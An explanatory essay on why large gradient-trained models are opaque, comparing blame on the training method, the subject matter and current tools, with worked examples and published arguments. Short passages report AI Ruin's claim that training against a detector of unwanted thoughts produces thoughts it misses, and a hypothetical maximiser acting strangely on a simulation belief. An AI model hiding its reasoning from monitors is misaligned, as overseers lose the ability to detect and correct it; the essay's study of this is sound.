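# Why large gradient-trained AI models are opaque: a flaw in the training method or a limit of current tools

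## What opacity means and how gradient training produces it

A machine learning system is opaque when people cannot say why it gives the outputs it gives, even with full access to the numbers inside it. The term applies above all to large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other recent AI. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network's answers come out right, but they do not write the rules by which it produces those answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his fellow founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei contrasts them with ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody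 can say precisely why it chooses one word over another.

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes and how. People inside and outside the field disagree about why this is so hard. Some blame the training procedure, some blame the complexity of what any capable system has to learn, and some blame immature tools for reading networks.

### Gradient descent, one weight at a time

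Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all large models, repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the network computes.

The smallest case has a single weight. Let the model multiply its input by a weight w, which starts at 0.5. For the input 2 the model outputs 1, but the right answer, the target, is 3. A common measure of the miss is the squared error, (output − target)², which here comes to (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the slope of that error: how fast it changes as w changes. For this model the slope equals 2 × input × (output − target), or 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the error. The update rule subtracts the gradient, scaled down by a step size, from the old weight. With a step size of 0.1:

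new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The model now outputs 2.6, and the error has fallen from 4 to 0.16. A second step moves w to 1.46 and cuts the error to 0.0064. The weight is approaching 1.5, the value that gives exactly 3. Although nobody supplied that value, anyone can see what the finished weight does by looking at it.

This is already harder with two weights. Suppose the output is input × w₁ × w₂, with w₁ at 0.5 and w₂ at 1. The model again outputs 1, and one step of the same size takes the weights to 1.3 and 1.4. If the starting values are swapped, the step ends at 1.4 and 1.3. Any pair whose product is 1.5 solves the problem perfectly, so the data determine only the product, and which pair training reaches depends on the starting point. A reader who finds that w₁ is 1.3 learns nothing from it without looking at w₂. Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning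 Opacity in Machine Learning* that the same holds at any scale, because the update to each weight depends on the current values of all the others, and each change alters the gradient for the others at the next step.

### From two weights to trillions

A neuron is a unit in a network that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function whose graph is not a straight line, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Activations vary with the input, while the parameters stay fixed once training has ended. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. If the function's graph were a straight line through zero, a stack of layers would collapse into one big multiplication, just as w₁ and w₂ collapse into their product.

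Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens' lists. Another part, the feed-forward network, consists of neurons like those above and works on one token at a time. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list into a score for every token that could come next. An early layer can therefore pass information to a much later one only by adding it to the same list that every other layer adds to.

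The list is short compared with the number of weights that act on it. The model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has 102.6 billion parameters in 48 layers, and its list is 4,096 numbers long. It uses about 12 billion of those parameters to process each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger. Kimi (2026) announced it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi's model card lists 93 layers and 104 billion parameters active at a time. Training updates every parameter in these models by the same rule that took w from 0.5 to 1.3. An algorithm called backpropagation works out all the slopes in one backward sweep through the layers.

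Researchers would like to find features inside such a model. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. Amodei recounts that researchers studying early image models found a neuron that detected cars and traced its connections to neurons that detected wheels. The car neuron responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. A connected group of parts that carries out an identifiable task like this is called a circuit. In language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas, possibly because networks represent more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Examining the neurons one by one therefore does not give a list of what the model represents.

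### Why full access is not an explanation

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a deep network is "fully transparent" in a strictly mathematical sense. For example, Moonshot has published all of K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can record every activation.

A large model does too much arithmetic for a person to work through by hand. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) calculates that in a standard transformer whose residual stream is d numbers wide, the attention weight matrices alone require 4d² multiplications per layer for each token. With 48 layers and a width of 4,096, that makes about 3.2 billion. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about a century to finish them for a single token, and that leaves out the feed-forward networks.

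Running a computation slowly enough for a human to examine each step would not make it transparent either. The philosopher Paul Humphreys once suggested that it would, but Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the obstacle. With the weights and the input, one can trace every neuron's response to a picture and predict how the network will classify it. One still does not know why the network got the picture right, how much each neuron contributed, or what the steps accomplish together.

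The code that trains the network poses no such difficulty. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that students in a first machine learning class often write their own version of backpropagation. Creel distinguishes two algorithms in any learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. The learning algorithm may fit on a few pages while the learned one takes up a hundred billion numbers, and a reader who understands the pages may have no idea what the numbers do. Stein and Raidl illustrate how little a short rule can reveal about its results with the logistic map, which biologists use to model populations. The map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4 × x × (1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530, while 0.52 gives 0.996.

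Stein and Raidl think that gradient descent has some of this character, so that even the training process is only partly understood. They cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio, who changed only the range of the random starting weights and saw test error differ by up to 12%, and by He and colleagues, who found a task that a network learned with one method of setting the starting weights but not with another. They admit it is debatable whether these changes were small. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would mean changing how networks learn. But they are writing about how hard it is to predict the course of training. A finished network no longer changes while researchers examine it, and they could in principle understand it even if nobody could have predicted it.

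### Kinds of opacity

Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency that a system can lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. A scientist can have one without the others. Cosmologists who knew which calculation they wanted ran it in two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had missed. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data even when the program has no fault.

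On this account, trained networks lack functional transparency. Creel allows that, for smaller networks at least, one can in a sense know how the code works, since every neuron's response is traceable. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* takes a stricter view, arguing that nobody can know how the weights carry out an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is. The disagreement depends largely on whether the arithmetic alone counts as structure. Interpretability researchers don't count it, because they want to know what each part of the arithmetic is for.

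Anders Søgaard instead distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. Søgaard tests five properties of deep networks that people have blamed for opacity. For each property, he starts with a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of if-else questions) or a small Naive Bayes classifier (which combines one simple probability per clue). He then adds the property and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

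| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Bent functions, as in neurons | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches of data in sequence | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

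Size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, since a decision tree with a million nested questions is hard to follow in much the same way as a network. Size does not produce training-opacity, because each parameter of a huge Naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic that anyone can calculate from the data. Incrementality does produce it, even in a network with two parameters, because thousands of examples, in an order that nobody recorded, have adjusted each one. But incrementality does not cause inference-opacity. A random draw of starting weights could produce the identical network with no training, and that copy would be just as hard to read.

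This last argument shows that readability depends only on the final weights. Gradient descent could still contribute to opacity if it tends to reach weights that are harder to read than those another method would have found.

The finding about size also doesn't settle how bad the problem is, because some large objects have short summaries. Søgaard treats reading a network as a kind of summarising, in which a shorter account is easier to grasp but less faithful. Some methods can delete 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 of every million, far more than anyone can take in.

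Like "opaque", the word "interpretable" has several meanings, and Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes them. A model may be interpretable because a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability), because each part has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or because its training provably arrives at a unique solution (algorithmic transparency). Many researchers instead mean that a model can be explained after the fact (post hoc explanation), for example with a verbal justification or a heat map over an image. Such explanations may be useful without describing the mechanism. A model can be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. A linear model with thousands of inputs is harder to work through than a compact neural network, and even a simple linear model can mislead, since the weight that connects vaccination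 with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also takes age into account.

### Three explanations

The training-method explanation is that models are opaque because of how gradient descent builds them. Gradient descent adjusts weights only to reduce error, so if a tidy set of weights and a tangled one give the same error, the update rule does not favour the tidy one. Amodei agrees that models are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls them "giant inscrutable matrices".

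The subject-matter explanation is that any system that had learned as much about the world would be just as hard to interpret, whatever method produced it. A model that can discuss tax law, chess openings and Portuguese slang has to contain a great deal of detail, and there may be no short way to describe it. The opacity of the human brain fits this explanation and the training-method explanation equally well. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that humans, who also know a great deal about the world, lack every form of transparency it describes. But evolution and experience, like training, shaped the brain without regard for legibility.

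The tools explanation is that models have readable structure that current methods do not yet recover. Amodei comes closest to this view. He bets that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

The training method, the subject matter and the limits of current tools can all contribute to a model's opacity at once. A model might hold an enormous number of facts, store them in a tangle that a different training method would have avoided, and still become easier to understand with better tools. How much each cause contributes matters because the remedies differ. If training is the main cause, developers could change it. If the subject matter is, changing the training method would help little, and people would have to settle for partial explanations. If the tools are, the models can stay as they are while researchers develop better ones.

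All three explanations predict that nobody can fully read today's models, so that fact doesn't help us choose between them. Comparisons that vary one thing at a time are more informative. The training-method explanation becomes more likely if two systems learn the same material equally well by different methods and one is much easier to read. The subject-matter explanation becomes more likely if systems of very different design all become harder to read as they learn more, and if those built to be easy to read fall behind on complex tasks. The tools explanation becomes more likely if new methods keep explaining more of the same unaltered model, with descriptions accurate enough to predict what happens when researchers change one of its parts.

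## The argument that the training method is at fault

Yudkowsky made his best-known complaint about gradient training in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He wrote that people have "no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". As a reason, he argued in another item that developers have no general way to give a system particular inner properties, or to verify that it has them, because the error measure that drives training depends only on the system's outputs. In the two-weight model above, the error depended only on the product of the weights, so training could not make either weight stand for anything in particular.

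The strongest form of the argument has four premises. The first is that gradient training favours correct outputs, however the network produces them. The second, which follows from the first, is that nobody assigned a meaning to any part of the finished network. The third is that working out what a network's parts mean after training is much harder than building a system from parts whose meaning is already known. The fourth is that another method could build equally capable systems from meaningful parts. Few people dispute that training scores only outputs. Most of the disagreement is about whether a better method exists. Without one, developers have nothing to switch to, even if the first three premises are true.

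### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare's summary, they argue that much of the danger comes from today's AI being "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers do not design it in detail.

Researchers who study the insides of models accept this description. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares a model to a tomato plant. A gardener can plant the seed, water it and weed around it, and still ask "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Amodei develops the same comparison. The gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, and the AI developer chooses the architecture, kind of data and learning algorithm, but neither chooses the resulting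 structure.

But Amodei and Olah conclude that people need better tools, which Amodei likens to an MRI scanner for AI. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Calling models "grown" does not rule this out. Botanists have learned how tomato plants make sugar and move water, even though nobody designed them. As Trott observes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, people who cannot explain a toaster oven assume that somebody can. A grown system has no designer who can explain it, so researchers have to work out the explanation themselves. How hard that is depends on how tangled the system's structure is, which cannot be inferred from the word "grown".

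Developers might also control training more closely. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which doesn't correct itself based on its results. The company wants to close the loop by using interpretability to guide training as it happens. *AGI Ruin* objects to one way of doing this, arguing that training a model against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly produces ones the detector misses.

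### The Deep Blue comparison

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give Deep Blue as an example of crafted AI. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write that its engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, including those it generated while running, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. Interpretability researchers usually find something weaker, such as a concept that a number is associated with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to biochemists suspecting that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease.

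Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come only between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to handling the most serious problems in AI. That range is a hundredfold wide and has no unit of measurement. They also put the field at less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, and say they did not calculate that figure either. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. If so, its slow progress is weak evidence against the training method, since such a small field might not have got far with a more readable system either. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They note that biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and better funded, but they think the gap also suggests that interpretability is hard.

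Deep Blue also differs from large language models in several ways at once. Programmers wrote it by hand, but it only had to play chess, and a program that could discuss everything people write about might be hard to read however it was made. A fairer comparison is with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by gradient descent. AlphaZero plays the same game as Deep Blue, yet nobody can say what each of its weights means, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But AlphaZero also plays much better than Deep Blue did, and some of its extra strength may come from knowledge that no programmer could have written down.

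A number learned by gradient descent can still have a clear meaning. The programmer of a chess engine can choose one number to represent the value of a bishop, which it still represents after gradient descent has fitted it to thousands of games. The weights of a large network are different because nobody decided beforehand what each one would represent. The objection to the training method is therefore an objection to using gradient descent on a huge number of weights without assigned meanings.

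Knowing what every part of a system means also does not make the system predictable. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so its builders could not tell what move it would make without running it.

### Restricting how people build things

An analogy with computer security also supports the training-method explanation. Engineers make a complicated system secure by restricting how people build it, rather than letting them build it any way they like and then trying to secure the result. Proving a program secure can be fairly easy if the programmer wrote it in a strict formal language with a proof in mind, but it can be extremely hard to prove even modest things about an executable file from the internet whose author had no such aim.

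A programmer can guarantee that a program will stop by using only loops that run a fixed number of times, but with an arbitrary executable, it may be impossible in practice even to guess whether it stops. Similarly, people who write all their own code know they have not planted a backdoor (a deliberate hidden way in), while a stranger with only the finished file may never be sure. On this view, a model such as GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is like that finished file, and developers should look for other methods that produce only systems that people can prove safe.

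Defenders of this argument have used the Collatz conjecture as an illustration. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 5, gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it. If mathematicians can't settle a question about such a short rule, questions about a network full of arbitrary arithmetic could easily be just as hard.

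One version of the argument overstated the case by presenting Collatz as a problem about which people cannot prove even minimal things. Critics replied that mathematicians have proved a good deal. *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes* (Petojević and Tamura, 2026) summarises the results, beginning with Terras and Everett's proof that almost all starting numbers eventually fall below where they began. One critic cited a theorem that, for large enough n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers up to n reach 1. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, has a computer-checked proof that raises the exponent to 0.90. In September 2026 it released another, credited to Lech Mazur, that a positive fraction of all starting numbers reach 1, though the full conjecture remains open.

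Another critic pointed out that computers have settled the smaller cases. *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) describes a project that checked every number up to 2^71. Any 64-bit starting number therefore reaches 1, provided the program can store the larger numbers that come up along the way.

The corrected example supports a narrower claim. The theorems cover almost all numbers, or some share of them, but a proof of security has to cover every input, because an attacker will look for the exception. Checking every input is impossible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens, while 2^71 is only about 2.4 × 10^21.

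Yet the Collatz rule is an awkward example against gradient descent. A person wrote it, it fits in two lines, and each step has a clear meaning, so readable parts do not guarantee provable behaviour. Guaranteeing that takes further restrictions, such as loops of fixed length, and each restriction excludes some programs that people might want. Hand-written code also has accidental holes, such as when a programmer forgets to stop text typed into a web form from running as a database command. Restriction does work better than inspection where it is possible, but the argument includes no restriction that would allow anything as capable as a language model.

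### Separate parts for goals and beliefs

Before language models, some AI safety researchers did have a restriction in mind. They pictured a system with a world model, which predicts what will happen, a utility function, which expresses the system's goal by giving every outcome a score, and a decision rule that combines the two. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

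expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × its score)

Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs or a ramp. The stairs give it a 90% chance of arriving on time (score 10) and a 10% chance of falling (score −20), so their expected utility is 9 − 2 = 7. The ramp gives it a 99% chance of arriving late (score 8) and a 1% chance of falling, so its expected utility is 7.92 − 0.2 = 7.72. The robot takes the ramp. If an engineer changes the score for falling to −5, the expected utility becomes 8.5 for the stairs and 7.87 for the ramp, and the robot takes the stairs. The engineer can see which number changed the decision, and the robot's probability estimates for the stairs and the ramp stay the same.

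In a powerful system of this kind, the world model might hold a billion facts, too many for anyone to read. Researchers hoped this would not matter, because the goal and the decision rule would be short enough to examine, and they could prove the system would keep its goal as it improved itself. *What Even Is This Timeline* (2026) sets a higher standard, which requires the builders to understand how every part of the human brain works and be able to write code that does the same job.

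Language models have no separate decision rule that an engineer could detach and connect to a different world model. Training gives them a single task, predicting the next token. To predict what a character in a story will do, a model needs information about the world and about what the character wants, and the same update adjusts whichever weights help with either. Every layer also reads from and adds to the same residual stream, so nothing in the design keeps facts apart from aims. The model also has to learn concepts such as "cause" and "hypothesis" from text, whereas older AI designs would have built them in.

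Training may still produce parts that people can separate. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, cites work on a small network that could find its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. The researchers found a pattern of activations connected with the cheese using the first simple method they tried, although nobody had designed a place in the network for this goal. They could then use the pattern to mostly stop the network from seeking the cheese. But a maze offers few goals to tell apart, so the result is only modest evidence about language models.

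The older ideal also has weaknesses. A goal has to refer to things such as people or kindness, and a learning system keeps its concepts of these in its world model. Whoever writes the goal must therefore find the right concepts in the world model, which was supposed to be safe to leave unread. A strange belief can also lead to strange behaviour even when the goal is exactly as intended, and inspecting the goal would not reveal the problem. For example, a system built to make paperclips might come to believe that it lives in a simulation, and that the simulators will make real paperclips if it does something quite different.

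### Whether meaning can be recovered from a network

Other critics blame the way networks represent things. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for the structure of human thought, such as the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Walid Saba, writing in Communications of the ACM, draws on their work to argue that nobody will ever explain a deep network. In Saba's view, an explanation needs meaning, and meaning requires that one can recover the components of a compound. The expression (3 + 4) × 2 shows its components, but they can't be recovered from the result, 14, because endlessly many other calculations also give 14. Saba holds that networks pass on only numbers like 14.

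Saba's example is a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps. Someone might explain that a network labelled a picture "building" because this neuron's activation was 0.32, and that it would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Saba replies that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights produce 0.87. For instance, two inputs of 1 with weights of 0.5 and 0.37 give 0.87, as do inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.3 and 0.09.

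A researcher with the whole network does not need to reconstruct the two weights and two inputs from the 0.87, because they already have the weights and can record the inputs for the picture in question. The difficulty is finding out what the inputs stand for, and Saba's argument does not show that this is impossible. Saba grants that groups of hidden units usually represent recognisable features together, such as a cat's whiskers.

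Saba also concluded that networks would in theory need infinitely many examples to learn a pattern as simple as "someone likes something". Today's language models handle such sentences with whatever names a user puts in, so this prediction has failed. Even if the argument were sound, it would not show that gradient descent in particular is at fault, because it would apply equally to an identical network produced by drawing the weights at random.

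### The "white box" reply

Some people object to the word "inscrutable" because developers have so much access to a network. They can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input to see what happens. They can also calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the output. Neuroscientists can't do this with a living brain. Some therefore call networks "white boxes", a term from computer security for systems whose insides the analyst can see.

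1a3orn adds that the other known routes to general intelligence would be harder to study. Biological neurons fire at different times, and in a machine made of physical artificial neurons, just reading a connection's strength could be a huge task. 1a3orn attributes the remaining difficulty to how much there is to learn from human text, not to the matrices.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Developers can see and change everything in a model, but it might still take them decades to explain intuitively why it produced one answer rather than another. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that neuroscientists understand brains better than AI researchers understand their models, despite having much worse access to brains.

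Access can nevertheless lead to an explanation, as Yudkowsky saw in a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab. Many language models at the time answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers had collected the words and sentences that most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise them in English. When Llama gave the wrong answer, the researchers looked up the positions that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest were related to the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, Llama gave the right answer.

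Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. *AGI Ruin* had predicted that the contents of such models would probably be too alien to translate well into human thought, even if people could see them. In this case they translated easily, although a method that relies on English summaries is bound to favour things that have English names.

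The researchers' success with an ordinary gradient-trained model is evidence against the idea that people cannot understand such a network after training. It does not show how much less work the same bug would have taken in an equally capable system built another way.

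## The argument that any capable learner would be as hard to read

The five-line Python program that Yudkowsky compared with Llama contains nothing about dates or Bible verses, so "9.11" can only be a number in it. According to the subject-matter explanation, this difference matters more than Llama's training method, because a system becomes harder to read as it learns more about more subjects.

### Where the facts go

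Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put the argument as a dilemma in a comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). A capable AI needs the information that tires are usually black, and programmers either write this fact into the source code or they don't.

If programmers write the colour of tires into the source code by hand, they also have to write in that muddy tires look brown, that some bicycle tires are white, and so on for every other subject. The code would grow until nobody could keep track of it. The builders of Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense by hand, had reason to know this. If programmers don't write these facts in, the source code must define an algorithm that learns the colour of tires from data. That algorithm may be short and readable, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, a model Yudkowsky counts as inscrutable.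 The facts would be in what the algorithm produces, which will be long because the world is complicated. An adult knows perhaps 20,000 words, and a model with 175,000 parameters, a millionth the size of GPT-3, would have fewer than nine parameters for each of those words and everything connected with it.

The dilemma is a strong objection to the hope that readable source code will make a system readable. It is a weaker objection to the proposal that a system learn its facts but store them in a known format, such as one entry per concept with its parts and exceptions. Byrnes grants that a learning process could be more legible than today's, but thinks this would mostly help people understand how a system learns, not what it has learned.

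In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn predicts that any model with a perplexity as low as a transformer's, whatever its format, will "present great initial interpretive difficulty". Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. 1a3orn reasons that models form representations to suit their subject. Image models build up from lines to curves, eyes and faces. Text can be about anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so a model of text needs far more representations.

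The word "initial" makes this prediction easy to accept. Two systems could both be very hard to read at first, and one could still take a tenth as much work to understand. The stronger claim, that no system with the same perplexity would be simpler, is about every possible program, and nobody has a way to survey them.

1a3orn also compares critics of "inscrutable matrices" to an astronomer in 1600 who gives up on Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations, which Kepler later used to discover the laws of planetary motion. The comparison fits the subject-matter explanation badly, because Kepler could make sense of the tables thanks to the few short laws that planets follow. The colour of tires, the details of tax law and the meanings of slang words do not follow from a few laws, so a model of text may have to store many such facts separately.

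### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a transformer can store. They trained small models on random token sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2^11), so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704 bits.

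After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the same sequences using the model's predictions. The number of bits saved is how much the model memorised. This amount rose as they enlarged the dataset, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

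At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold:

1,000,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 trillion bits = 450 billion bytes, or 450 GB

A book in plain text takes up about 1 MB, so this is roughly 450,000 books. A person who read one a day would need more than 1,200 years to read them all.

The figure is only a rough guide. It assumes that the rate measured in models with at most about 20 million parameters stays the same in a model 50,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Estimates based on facts instead of random tokens are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At those rates, a trillion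 parameters would hold 250 GB or 125 GB. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts.

The comparison with books is also misleading because a model doesn't mostly store text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens, so it must rely largely on patterns that many texts share. In their own experiments with real text, models began to generalise once the dataset exceeded their capacity. They retained less about particular passages and got better at predicting new ones. Anyone trying to read such a model would have to make sense of these shared patterns, which nobody has written down.

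The weights also take up much more space than the information they can hold. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a trillion weights take up 2,000 GB. When Morris and colleagues used 32 bits per weight instead of 16, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Even if the subject matter requires a long description, it does not seem to require one as long as the list of weights.

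### What labels add

Some other kinds of AI look easier to read because their parts have names. A well-known example is a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In one such graph, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wetness makes the pavement slippery.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that readers understand such a graph mostly through its variable names, which the system does not use. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would leave every calculation unchanged. The same mathematics could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work, and nothing in the calculations shows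 which of the two situations the graph represents.

Wentworth sees interpretability as the work of finding out what the parts of a system correspond to. A node labelled "tree" might respond to anything tall and green, so researchers would have to test it against the world as they would a neuron. Ordinary programs have the same problem on a small scale. Many bugs come from a variable that no longer holds what its name suggests, such as a total price that leaves out tax. Wentworth suggests it is lucky that neural networks are ahead, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled neuron for one they understand.

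A label does carry information if a person has made sure it is true, for example by connecting the "rain" node to a rain gauge. People can do this for a handful of nodes, but not for a billion that a program has inferred from data.

Byrnes thinks the title of Wentworth's essay goes too far. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is plainly easier to read. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion respectively, people can read neither. Byrnes would say only that systems based on logic or probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too". This weaker claim still shows that a change of notation would not make a large system readable. It leaves open whether some other method could do the work of a language model with far fewer parts.

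### Legg's theorem

The arguments above depend on how complicated the world is. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved the more abstract result that a program that can learn every pattern up to a given level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

In this theorem, a predictor is a program that reads a finite string of 0s and 1s and always guesses the next digit. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The complexity of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

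The proof starts by constructing an infinite sequence of digits that a given predictor p always gets wrong. The first digit is the opposite of what p predicts before it has seen any digits. Each later digit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing all the digits before it.

For example, suppose p guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The first digit is then 1, so p guesses 1 next and the second digit is 0, and the sequence continues as 10101010... A programmer could improve p so that it continues the alternation whenever all the digits so far have alternated. The construction then gives 10010101..., and the improved predictor gets every digit wrong.

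The sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. To produce it, a program needs a copy of p and a few extra lines to run p, write the opposite digit and repeat. Call the length of those extra lines c, which is the same for every predictor. Then:

K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose that p learns every sequence whose complexity is n or less. It does not learn the sequence just constructed, so the complexity of that sequence must be more than n. Therefore:

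n < K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c, which means that K(p) > n − c

If c is 500 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must be more than 999,500 bits long. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. The theorem also holds for predictors that give probabilities instead of definite guesses, because one can always build a sequence from whichever digit the predictor rates as less likely at each step.

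Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes an older form of the argument. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used it against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal method of inductive reasoning, and concluded that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Legg added a calculation of how long a predictor has to be.

Legg also proved that in any consistent formal system that can express such statements, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n once n is large enough (probably around 1,000 bits). If a proof existed, a short program could find it by checking all possible proofs in order, and could then print the predictor. The predictor would therefore have a short description, which the first theorem rules out.

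### What the theorem leaves open

Legg's theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. A useful system does not have to do that, so the theorem does not support the conclusion some people draw from it, that AI systems must become harder to interpret as they improve. A program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex the beginning is. Legg notes that other simple predictors can learn subtler patterns more complex than themselves.

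The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely hard to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that fits those digits. This predictor is useless in practice because after 100 digits it would need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next guess. A version of the theorem does hold for measures of complexity that count running time, since running a predictor p and reversing its answer takes little longer than running p. But under such a measure, a short predictor could meet the complexity requirement just by running slowly.

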